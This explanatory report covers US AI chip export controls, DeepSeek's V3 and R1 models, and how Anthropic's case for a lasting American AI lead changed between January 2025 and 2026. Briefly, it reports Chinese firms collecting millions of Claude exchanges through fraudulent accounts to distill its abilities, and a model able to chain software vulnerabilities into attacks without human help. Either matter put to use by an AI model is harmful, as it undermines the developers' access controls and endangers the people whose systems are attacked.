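# Anthropic's Case for Chip Export Controls and a Unipolar AI World

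## AI chips, export controls and the DeepSeek releases

US export controls on AI chips require a government licence to sell the most powerful chips to China and some other countries. The Department of Commerce introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, has argued for stricter ones. In the best-known version of its case, from January 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the controls would decide whether the world became "unipolar", with very powerful AI only in the hands of the US and its allies, or "bipolar", with China having it too. He was responding to the release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American ones and was apparently built for a few million dollars. Many people had concluded from it that the controls had failed.

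### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly it predicts the next token, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done simultaneously. An AI chip can perform hundreds of trillions of these operations a second. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first developed for video games. Running the trained model to answer users, which is called inference, also needs chips, because each token of an answer takes another pass through the weights. The computing power used for training and inference is usually called compute.

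According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the training. DeepSeek reports that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or more than 300 years on a single chip. It used 2,048 chips and finished the main stage in under two months.

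Frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, have generally needed many more chips than that. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s, an older type of chip, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute behind the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. By 2025 the leading AI supercomputers held more than 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put Meta's Prometheus data centre at the equivalent of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2026, and found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Developers use these chips for research experiments and serving customers as well as for training.

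A chip's usefulness for AI depends on its connections and memory as well as its raw computing speed. Thousands of chips working on one model must constantly exchange results, so they need fast links between them. Each chip also needs fast access to data in memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explained that with slow memory, a processor can sit idle most of the time. For this reason, every advanced AI chip now comes with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor.

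Very few companies can make AI chips or the memory they use. Nvidia is the leading designer, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* also counts Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei among the major vendors. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so TSMC in Taiwan manufactures its AI chips. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern onto silicon and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By one industry estimate that CSIS cited, HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

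Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. A 2020 US rule stopped TSMC from manufacturing Huawei's designs, which left Huawei largely dependent on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The Dutch government blocks sales of EUV lithography machines to China, so SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer detail. In early 2025, CSIS judged Huawei to be at least one to two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing.

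### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies need a BIS licence to send listed goods to restricted destinations. BIS reviews applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban, although it can still approve individual cases. BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names particular companies and requires licences for a wider range of sales to them.

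Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for goods that a foreign company makes outside the US with American technology, software or equipment. The rule matters a great deal for AI chips because the processors come from Taiwan and most of the HBM from South Korean firms. BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, according to CSIS, so enforcement depends heavily on how carefully exporters check their own customers.

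Chip controls limit what Chinese AI developers can buy now, while controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories will be able to produce later. Without the machine controls, China could respond to a chip ban by making the chips itself. Machines that reached Chinese factories before a rule took effect can still produce chips afterwards.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rules in October 2022, it gave mainly military reasons, including China's use of advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, and also cited surveillance and human rights abuses (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). At a briefing that month, BIS linked the rules to National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's broader goal to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Using export controls to hold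 a lead was therefore official policy more than two years before Amodei's essay.

The rules required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made sufficiently advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set the threshold at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer.

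An AI chip needed a licence only if it met two criteria. The first was a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The second was a performance score of 4,800 or more, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of roughly 15,800, and its links were also over the limit. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with the links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Its computing speed was essentially the same as the H100's, but the slower links meant it didn't need a licence.

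By October 2023, BIS had come to believe that such chips could offer "nearly comparable" training capability, so it dropped link speed from the test. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence. So did a chip scoring 1,600 or more if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, reached 5.92. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller modern chips to get the same computing power, without restricting older, less efficient chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density threshold would capture the H800, but that chip's performance score was more than three times the 4,800 limit, so it needed a licence whatever its density.

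BIS also added a lower band, in which exporters had to notify it before shipping and wait for a decision. The band covered data-centre chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, according to specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*. It fell just outside the band because its score was below 2,400 and its density was below 3.2. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

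| Chip | Performance score | How it differed from the H100 | Licence needed for China from |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | – | October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | slower links between chips | late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | about 15% of the arithmetic, faster memory | 2025 |

The H20 was a much poorer chip for training, but its memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second, more than the H100's. Memory speed often limits inference, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights as it generates an answer. The 2023 test did not measure memory.

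In December 2024, BIS restricted sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China as a separate component. CSIS found that until then Chinese firms could still buy HBM in massive volumes, and that Huawei got most of its supply from Samsung. The restriction targeted China's ability to build its own AI chips, and the H20 stayed on sale. The package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entities to the Entity List. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI with military potential and impair its effort to build its own chip industry.

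The 2023 rules stopped Chinese companies from buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, but CSET pointed out that they could still rent such chips from cloud companies, including American ones. This is called remote access, which means using chips in a data centre abroad over a network, without importing them. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was partly an attempt to close this gap, but four months later the government announced that it would rescind the rule.

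### Anthropic and its interest in the outcome

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company says its purpose is to make the transition to powerful AI go safely. It earns its money from Claude subscriptions and from fees paid by businesses that build Claude into their own software. Programming is one of Claude's main uses.

Claude's programming skill also matters to the argument about leads, because AI developers can use their own models to write code, run experiments and otherwise speed up work on the next model. The strongest form of this AI-accelerated AI research, in which each generation of AI largely builds the next, is called recursive self-improvement.

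Anthropic has a commercial interest in strict controls. Chinese developers compete with it, and some give away models that customers would otherwise pay an American company for. Anthropic is also a very large user of chips. It probably had access to more than a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, out of a world total of over 15 million. It rents most of this capacity from cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes. When chips are scarce, these suppliers might be able to buy the chips that China cannot. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check its factual claims against evidence from other sources, though it does not make the argument for controls wrong.

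### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and was little known outside the field until the winter of 2024–25. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model whose weights anyone could download. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat every other openly available model and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

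The cost drew even more attention. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, which was soon widely repeated as "$6 million". The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes the cost of earlier research and trial experiments from this figure. The figure also doesn't reflect the price of buying the hardware. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each, and at that price 2,048 chips would cost about $50 million. Amodei also disputed the comparison with American spending.

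R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On mathematics and programming tests, it scored close to OpenAI's o1, which had introduced the approach four months earlier. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3 and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The first version, R1-Zero, was rewarded through automatic checks, such as whether the final answer was correct or the code ran. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, treats R1-Zero as a demonstration that a model can learn to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement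 learning with training on selected answers, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes.

DeepSeek also improved V3's reasoning by training it on the outputs of an R1-series model that was not yet public, a technique called distillation. Both models were DeepSeek's own, but a developer can distill a competitor's model if it can collect enough of that model's answers.

On 27 January, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few.

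Many commentators also concluded that the controls had failed. This conflated two claims. The first was that China could get enough chips despite the rules. The second was that clever engineering had made chips less important, in which case the controls would matter little even if they worked perfectly. V3 was weak evidence for the first claim, at least for the rules then in force, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to pass the 2022 test and could lawfully sell to China until late 2023. The second claim was a more serious challenge to supporters of controls, and Amodei published his reply to it before the end of the month.

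## Anthropic's argument from chips to a lasting lead

In his reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the commentators: DeepSeek's success had made the controls even more important. He had already made a shorter case for them in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025, with Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021. The essay gives much more of the reasoning, which comes down to eight premises and a conclusion:

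1. More compute in training gives smoothly better models. (Empirical)
2. When training gets more efficient, companies use the savings to build better models, so they don't buy fewer chips. (Empirical)
3. DeepSeek's low costs were in line with the existing trend. (Empirical)
4. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. (Empirical, but a forecast)
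5. American companies will have that many chips, and China will have them only if the controls are weak or badly enforced. (Empirical, also a forecast)
6. A country with such AI could take a commanding military and economic lead. (Theoretical)
7. Because AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead could become a lasting one. (Theoretical)
8. It is better for democracies to hold that lead than for China's government to hold it. (Political)

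Conclusion: the US should close the gaps in its chip controls and enforce them well.

The argument depends on some of these premises more than others. If AI could not speed up AI research, the controls would still delay China, but there would be less reason to think the delay would lead to a lasting advantage. If the 2026–2027 forecast were a decade too early, China would have time to build its own chip industry.

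### Why cheaper training doesn't mean fewer chips

Amodei began with three "dynamics" of AI development. The first is the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document while at OpenAI. All else being equal, a model improves smoothly as its developer spends more on training. In his made-up example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

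Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same quality from less compute, which Amodei calls compute multipliers. With a multiplier of 2, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

A company that finds a twofold multiplier can save $5 million or spend the full $10 million on a better model. In Amodei's example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so spending the full amount would raise the score from 40% to about 46%. He argued that companies choose the better model, and usually increase their budgets as well, because more intelligent systems are worth so much more to them. This was his answer to the investors who sold Nvidia shares, who had treated AI as a product of fixed quality.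 Data centre construction since then supports him. The record for the largest single site was still rising fast in May 2026, long after DeepSeek published how it trained V3.

Developers also occasionally find a new kind of training to scale up. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, the text-prediction stage. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning, the method behind o1 and R1. Companies were still spending so little on it that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies could therefore make good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. Amodei thought R1 had probably cost DeepSeek very little once it had V3.

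He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies increased spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. In a footnote, he predicted that the controls would make the difference in chip numbers between DeepSeek and the major US companies "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres. He therefore expected it to become harder to catch up as cheaply as in early 2025.

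### Was DeepSeek's low cost on trend?

Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting. He praised V3's engineering, especially its handling of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for reuse, and its use of "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each token. But he thought V3's cost was roughly what anyone following the field should have expected.

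His calculation has two steps. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. A model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should therefore cost about a quarter as much to train a year later. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, which means that a developer could match it with half the compute that they needed. The two factors multiply:

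4 (a year of progress) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as the American models and still be on trend. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.6 million, and eight times that is about $45 million, which is consistent with Amodei's figure. CSET compared the same two costs and correctly concluded that DeepSeek had trained V3 for a fraction of what Sonnet cost. If Sonnet cost $30–50 million, that fraction is between a fifth and a ninth, far larger than in the popular story that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

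The result depends heavily on the inputs. The fourfold rate was a guess. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated 1.68-fold a year, although that covered only better algorithms and he believed progress had since sped up. At 1.68, the expected saving would be about 3.4-fold and V3 would be well ahead of trend. The elapsed time is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei described V3 as close to American models that were 7–10 months older. Over that period, a fourfold annual rate gives an expected saving of 4.5- to 6.3-fold. V3 would then be on trend only if Sonnet had cost about $25–35 million, and he declined to give its exact cost.

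These uncertainties have a limited effect on the argument. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a developer that is twice as efficient as the trend is only six months ahead of it. Even if Amodei underestimated DeepSeek's efficiency by a factor of two, V3 would not overturn the forecast that powerful AI needs millions of chips.

He also argued that DeepSeek had far more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that it had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. He put their cost at around $1 billion and guessed that the major US AI companies had only two to three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from its American competitors' and that its success did not show that a company could do without chips.

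The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* gives a different account of the fleet, listing 10,000 A100s and a cluster of 50,000 H800s. Both accounts support Amodei's point that DeepSeek had plenty of chips. He thought some had very likely been smuggled, and he read the mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. But if DeepSeek really had 50,000 H800s, which matched the H100's computing speed and were legal to buy until late 2023, the early controls had barely inconvenienced it. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supported the controls but concluded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected failures in how the US had first implemented them.

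Amodei more or less conceded the point about the past. He wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter of resources than US companies, and that he didn't believe the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. His case was about the next stage. He argued that a buyer can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

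### Unipolar or bipolar

The next stage was AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. Amodei called a data centre running millions of copies of it a "country of geniuses". He thought US companies would "definitely" have the chips for it, while China would have to import them because its own would not be competitive any time soon. He based this on a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). The article reported that there was not one noteworthy cluster of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China, and cited ASML's chief executive, who expected the restrictions to leave China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end chip manufacturing.

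Amodei argued that if China could import millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, but he did not expect a stable balance to follow. Even with equally good AI, he thought China could probably put more talent, money and attention into military uses of it, which, combined with its industrial base, could give it a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". This step is crucial because it makes a Chinese lead the probable alternative to an American one, but it is also one of the least supported in the essay. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes it in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, arguing that China is slow to put new technology to use. He gives the example of cloud computing, which Chinese businesses have adopted at half the American rate.

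Amodei wrote that if China could not get the chips, only the US and its allies would have these models, "at least temporarily". He hedged his claims about this world more than any others in the essay. He called it "unclear" whether it would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. The US and its allies "might" then take a commanding and long-lasting lead.

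His own figures suggest why he was cautious. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of four every year, a country with a quarter of the compute can reach that level one year later, and a country with a sixteenth can reach it two years later. This assumes that both countries learn of each efficiency gain at the same time and devote the same share of their compute to training. If so, a chip shortage causes a delay of fixed length. The leader keeps its advantage permanently only if it uses the delay to move further ahead, and the essay's only reason to think it could is that AI could speed up AI research.

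In footnote 10, on the phrase "durable advantage," Amodei limited the aim. He wrote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life, and that "the goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." This limit fits awkwardly with a policy of withholding chips, since the same chips can run models that design drugs and models that design weapons. Amodei did not explain how China would get the first without the second. It might buy the resulting medicines and other products from abroad.

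The Journal article has none of these hedges. Amodei and Pottinger told the incoming Trump administration that it could establish "a historic advantage" and perhaps extend American military pre-eminence. They wrote that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger in the decades after, because gains in AI "will likely compound on one another". The essay, published a few weeks later, describes this only as possible. The difference may come from the format, since an opinion article has little room for footnotes, but the essay's more cautious version better reflects what Amodei could defend.

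Readers quickly raised other doubts about the fork. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one commenter objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. Another replied that even then China probably wouldn't have enough compute to run them on a competitive scale. If that is right, the controls matter for using powerful AI as well as for training it, and a stolen model would be much less useful to a country without chips. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer rejected the fork altogether, arguing that export controls could change the pace of the competition but that the US would not monopolise AI and China would not be locked out.

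### How the argument had changed by May 2026

Anthropic restated its case on 14 May 2026 in a policy paper, "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* pointed out that President Trump was visiting China at the time and Congress was debating chip controls. The paper has the same structure as the January 2025 essay, with two possible futures and chips as the main difference between them, but most of the premises have changed.

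| | January 2025 essay | May 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of the decisive AI | most likely 2026–2027 | by 2028 |
| Better outcome | only the US and its allies have it | US models are 12–24 months ahead, and the lead is growing |
| Worse outcome | China has it too and may pull ahead | Chinese models are a few months behind, and China adopts AI faster |
| How China keeps up | buying or smuggling chips | smuggled chips, remote access, gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, distillation |
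| Stated aim | prevent Chinese military dominance | lead in model intelligence, domestic adoption and global distribution |

The paper does not use the words "unipolar" or "bipolar", and its better outcome is not unipolar in Amodei's original sense. In that outcome, US companies release a major new model in 2028 and China gets similar capabilities in 2029 or 2030. China therefore gets very powerful AI in both scenarios, but later in the better one. This claim is more modest than the essay's and easier to defend. It is also consistent with the rate at which costs are falling. If costs fall fourfold each year, a 4- to 16-fold shortage of compute would cause a delay of 12–24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that under stricter controls the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which implies a delay of about 21 months.

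Anthropic became more confident, however, that a lead would last. According to the essay, a lead "could be parlayed" into something durable, whereas according to the paper, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". The reasoning is that companies need compute to run the experiments through which they discover better algorithms, and that AI models will increasingly do this research themselves.

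Distillation is the largest addition to Anthropic's argument. In January 2025 Amodei declined to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models. By February 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic was accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The paper names distillation and access to American chips, through smuggling and foreign data centres, as the two main reasons Chinese models have stayed close. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company called for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation.

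Amodei had written that well-enforced export controls were "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips, and so the most important factor in which world would result. But if a company can acquire much of a model's ability by questioning it, a country can stay close without millions of chips, and chip controls alone can't secure the better outcome. Anthropic's partial answer is that this process, called distillation, itself requires a minimum amount of compute. The paper also says Chinese companies lack the revenue and capital to fund enough compute. If so, export controls were not the only obstacle to China getting the chips.

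Distillation also helps to explain why one of Amodei's predictions had not clearly come true. In January 2025 he expected that catching up would soon stop being cheap. Sixteen months later, Anthropic estimated that US models were at least several months ahead, and wrote that Chinese companies were "not far behind". Supporters of the controls can say that evasion and distillation hid the controls' effect, while sceptics can say that the chip shortage mattered less than Amodei had thought and that Anthropic then found another explanation. Both accounts fit a small gap in model quality, so choosing between them requires separate evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from distillation and from chips they are not supposed to have.

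The smuggling premise also needed revision. Anthropic mentions that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That amount falls between the $1 billion that Amodei had thought a buyer could hide and the $10 billion he had thought would be hard to hide. The paper also reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which they did not have to hide because the controls did not then cover remote access.

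Anthropic's assessment of past policy has also changed. The paper attributes the American compute lead partly to "decisive" action under the last three administrations. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Biden administration's action was neither decisive nor rapid enough.

### Four fronts and no finish line

The January 2025 essay treated AI leadership as a matter of who had the best models. Anthropic now divides the competition into four "fronts": model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability during the economic upheaval that AI may cause. It considers intelligence the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. Chips help on the first three fronts because companies need them both to train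 models and to serve customers. But a country could now lead in chips and still lose the competition, which was hard to imagine in the earlier version.

The division partly answers Bauschard (2026), who asks in *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's later writing, what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories and vehicles. In his view, what matters is a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other, such as a cyberattack that the other side can't detect or recover from. Anthropic names four fronts to lead on and, at least for model intelligence, a lead of 12–24 months. But that doesn't show that a lead of this size would be decisive in a conflict. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared a country three years behind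 in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Three years is longer than the lead Anthropic hopes for, and at a fourfold annual rate it would take a 64-fold advantage in compute.

The paper also denies that the competition has a finish line "after which one side will conclusively secure victory", and calls it an ongoing contest for advantage. Much of the urgency remains, however. Anthropic calls 2026 the likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, speaks of a chance to "lock in" the lead, and writes that what policymakers decide this year "will determine the future of transformative AI". These statements are consistent with an ongoing contest only if an early lead makes later rounds much easier to win, so Anthropic's argument still depends on the idea that leads compound.

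The aim has also grown. In the footnote to his essay, Amodei wanted only to prevent Chinese military dominance. In the better of the 2028 scenarios, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic's security reason for this is that countries that build on Chinese AI would come under Beijing's influence. But this outcome does not follow from the goal in the footnote, and it would also remove some of Anthropic's main competitors from most of the world market.

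Later in 2026, Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI development, which affects the premise about lasting leads. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He now thought that companies should pursue this process "very carefully, if at all", and in November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In January 2025, he had hoped that a temporary lead could last because of this same process. If American companies restrain it, they give up some of the compounding gains, and a Chinese company that doesn't restrain it could catch up. Amodei addressed this problem by saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies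 have, as quoted in a hostile commentary, Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. A longer lead would therefore give American companies more room to slow down for safety, and chip controls are a way to lengthen it.

### Does the deadline keep moving?

Ding published his critique about two weeks after the 2028 paper. He compared Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded. The first was the date when decisive AI would arrive, which had moved from 2026–2027 in the January 2025 forecast to "by 2028" in May 2026. Ding joked in ChinAI that he looked forward to next year's paper about the limited window before 2030, and wrote that he had been hearing since 2017 that human-level AI was two years away.

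Amodei's record gives Ding some support. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes a 2023 podcast in which Amodei said that human-level AI, in one sense, could arrive in "two or three years". In January 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The adolescence of technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be "considerably further out". In June he thought powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two. The forecast arrival date was roughly two years away in both January 2025 and May 2026.

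But the 2023 forecast was for a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour, which is a far lower bar than being smarter than almost everyone at almost everything. And the forecast slipped by at most a year between the essay and the paper, because "by 2028" could still mean 2027.

By December 2026 the original window had a year left, and AI had advanced considerably. In April Anthropic had given selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By June, as Amodei noted, AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and in November he described it as surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". No system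 yet met his full definition, but Ding's joke about a technology that is "always two years away from being two years away" fits December 2026 much worse than it fitted January 2025. The forecast could be a year late and still be broadly right, and an error of that size would only slightly weaken the case for controls.

Ding has a stronger point about what happens after such AI exists. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies because organisations had to change first. If AI affects national power only after ten years or more, the benefits of controls shrink and their drawbacks grow, since China would have time to build its own high-end chips and move its supply chains out of America's reach. Ding only briefly considered the possibility that AI could improve itself very quickly. He cited an OpenAI team of three engineers that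 built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time had to spend every Friday cleaning up after the AI. One reader of ChinAI replied that Ding had not taken rapid self-improvement seriously, and called this an analytical mistake.

People on both sides of the debate about controls accept that timing is the central question. In a January 2026 article summarised in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote that many decisions about chips depend on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or heading for a plateau. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly, and China is racing for it, they would tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability". Experts still disagree on this question. In a July 2026 interview with Rob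 Wiblin, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord said that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away and that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. The acceleration that Amodei reported dates from the same summer, so Ord may not have been able to take it into account.

### Are there only two scenarios?

Ding also objects to the choice he sees Anthropic offering its readers, between democratic AI under American leadership and worldwide authoritarian AI. He accepts that AI-assisted surveillance is a real concern, but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression will spread across the world if China keeps pace in AI. He also doubts that countries will face a choice between an all-American and an all-Chinese AI system. The American search company Perplexity, for example, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

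Anthropic presented the scenarios as hypothetical illustrations of how policy matters, and two contrasting cases can be useful without covering every outcome. But in the policy section it asks what would "ensure we land in scenario one", as if the only alternative were scenario two, the bad one. China is 12–24 months behind in scenario one and a few months behind in scenario two, so a lead of eight or ten months fits neither. Anthropic's estimate of the actual lead in May 2026, at least several months, was already close to scenario two. On that reading, scenario one is a large improvement on the present, while scenario two is roughly the present plus faster adoption in China. This makes scenario two more believable but less catastrophic, unless the same gap becomes much more dangerous as the models become more powerful, as Anthropic believes it would.

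Other writers have described intermediate outcomes. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, examines one future in which the US bargains with China over technology and another in which it robustly enforces its controls on chips and compute. It treats a path between the two as more likely than either. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes that both countries agree to slow down. He argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the deal he proposes would produce neither a commanding American lead nor an unrestrained race. Amodei's plan of September 2026 allows for something similar, since its third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he described that step as seeking agreement with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

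## What Anthropic asked governments to do, and what they did

Between March 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic asked the US government for measures on AI chips, chipmaking machines, foreign data centres and access to AI models. The government took up some, rejected others, and in one case did what Anthropic wanted but reversed itself within months. Many members of Congress wanted the same things, so Anthropic's requests did not necessarily cause the measures that followed them.

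| Request | First made | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the H20 | March 2025 | BIS required licences from April 2025, but agreed to grant them that summer |
| Agreements with countries that host more than 50,000 US chips in a data centre | March 2025 | No general requirement |
| Keep the Diffusion Rule and tighten it | March–April 2025 | BIS abandoned it in May 2025 and formally removed most of it in November 2026 |
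| No sales of H200-class chips to China | December 2025 | BIS has considered sales case by case since January 2026 |
| Restrict remote access to chips | December 2025 | Licence requirement since 19 November 2026 |
| Tighter controls on chipmaking machines | December 2025 | MATCH bill pending |

### The H20 and large data centres abroad

In early 2025 the White House invited advice on its AI Action Plan, the new administration's strategy for AI. Anthropic replied in March, and Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* quotes its main requests. One was to restrict Nvidia's H20, the chip that fell just outside the 2023 rules. Anthropic accepted that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training, but pointed out it excelled at generating text, which reinforcement learning needs a lot of.

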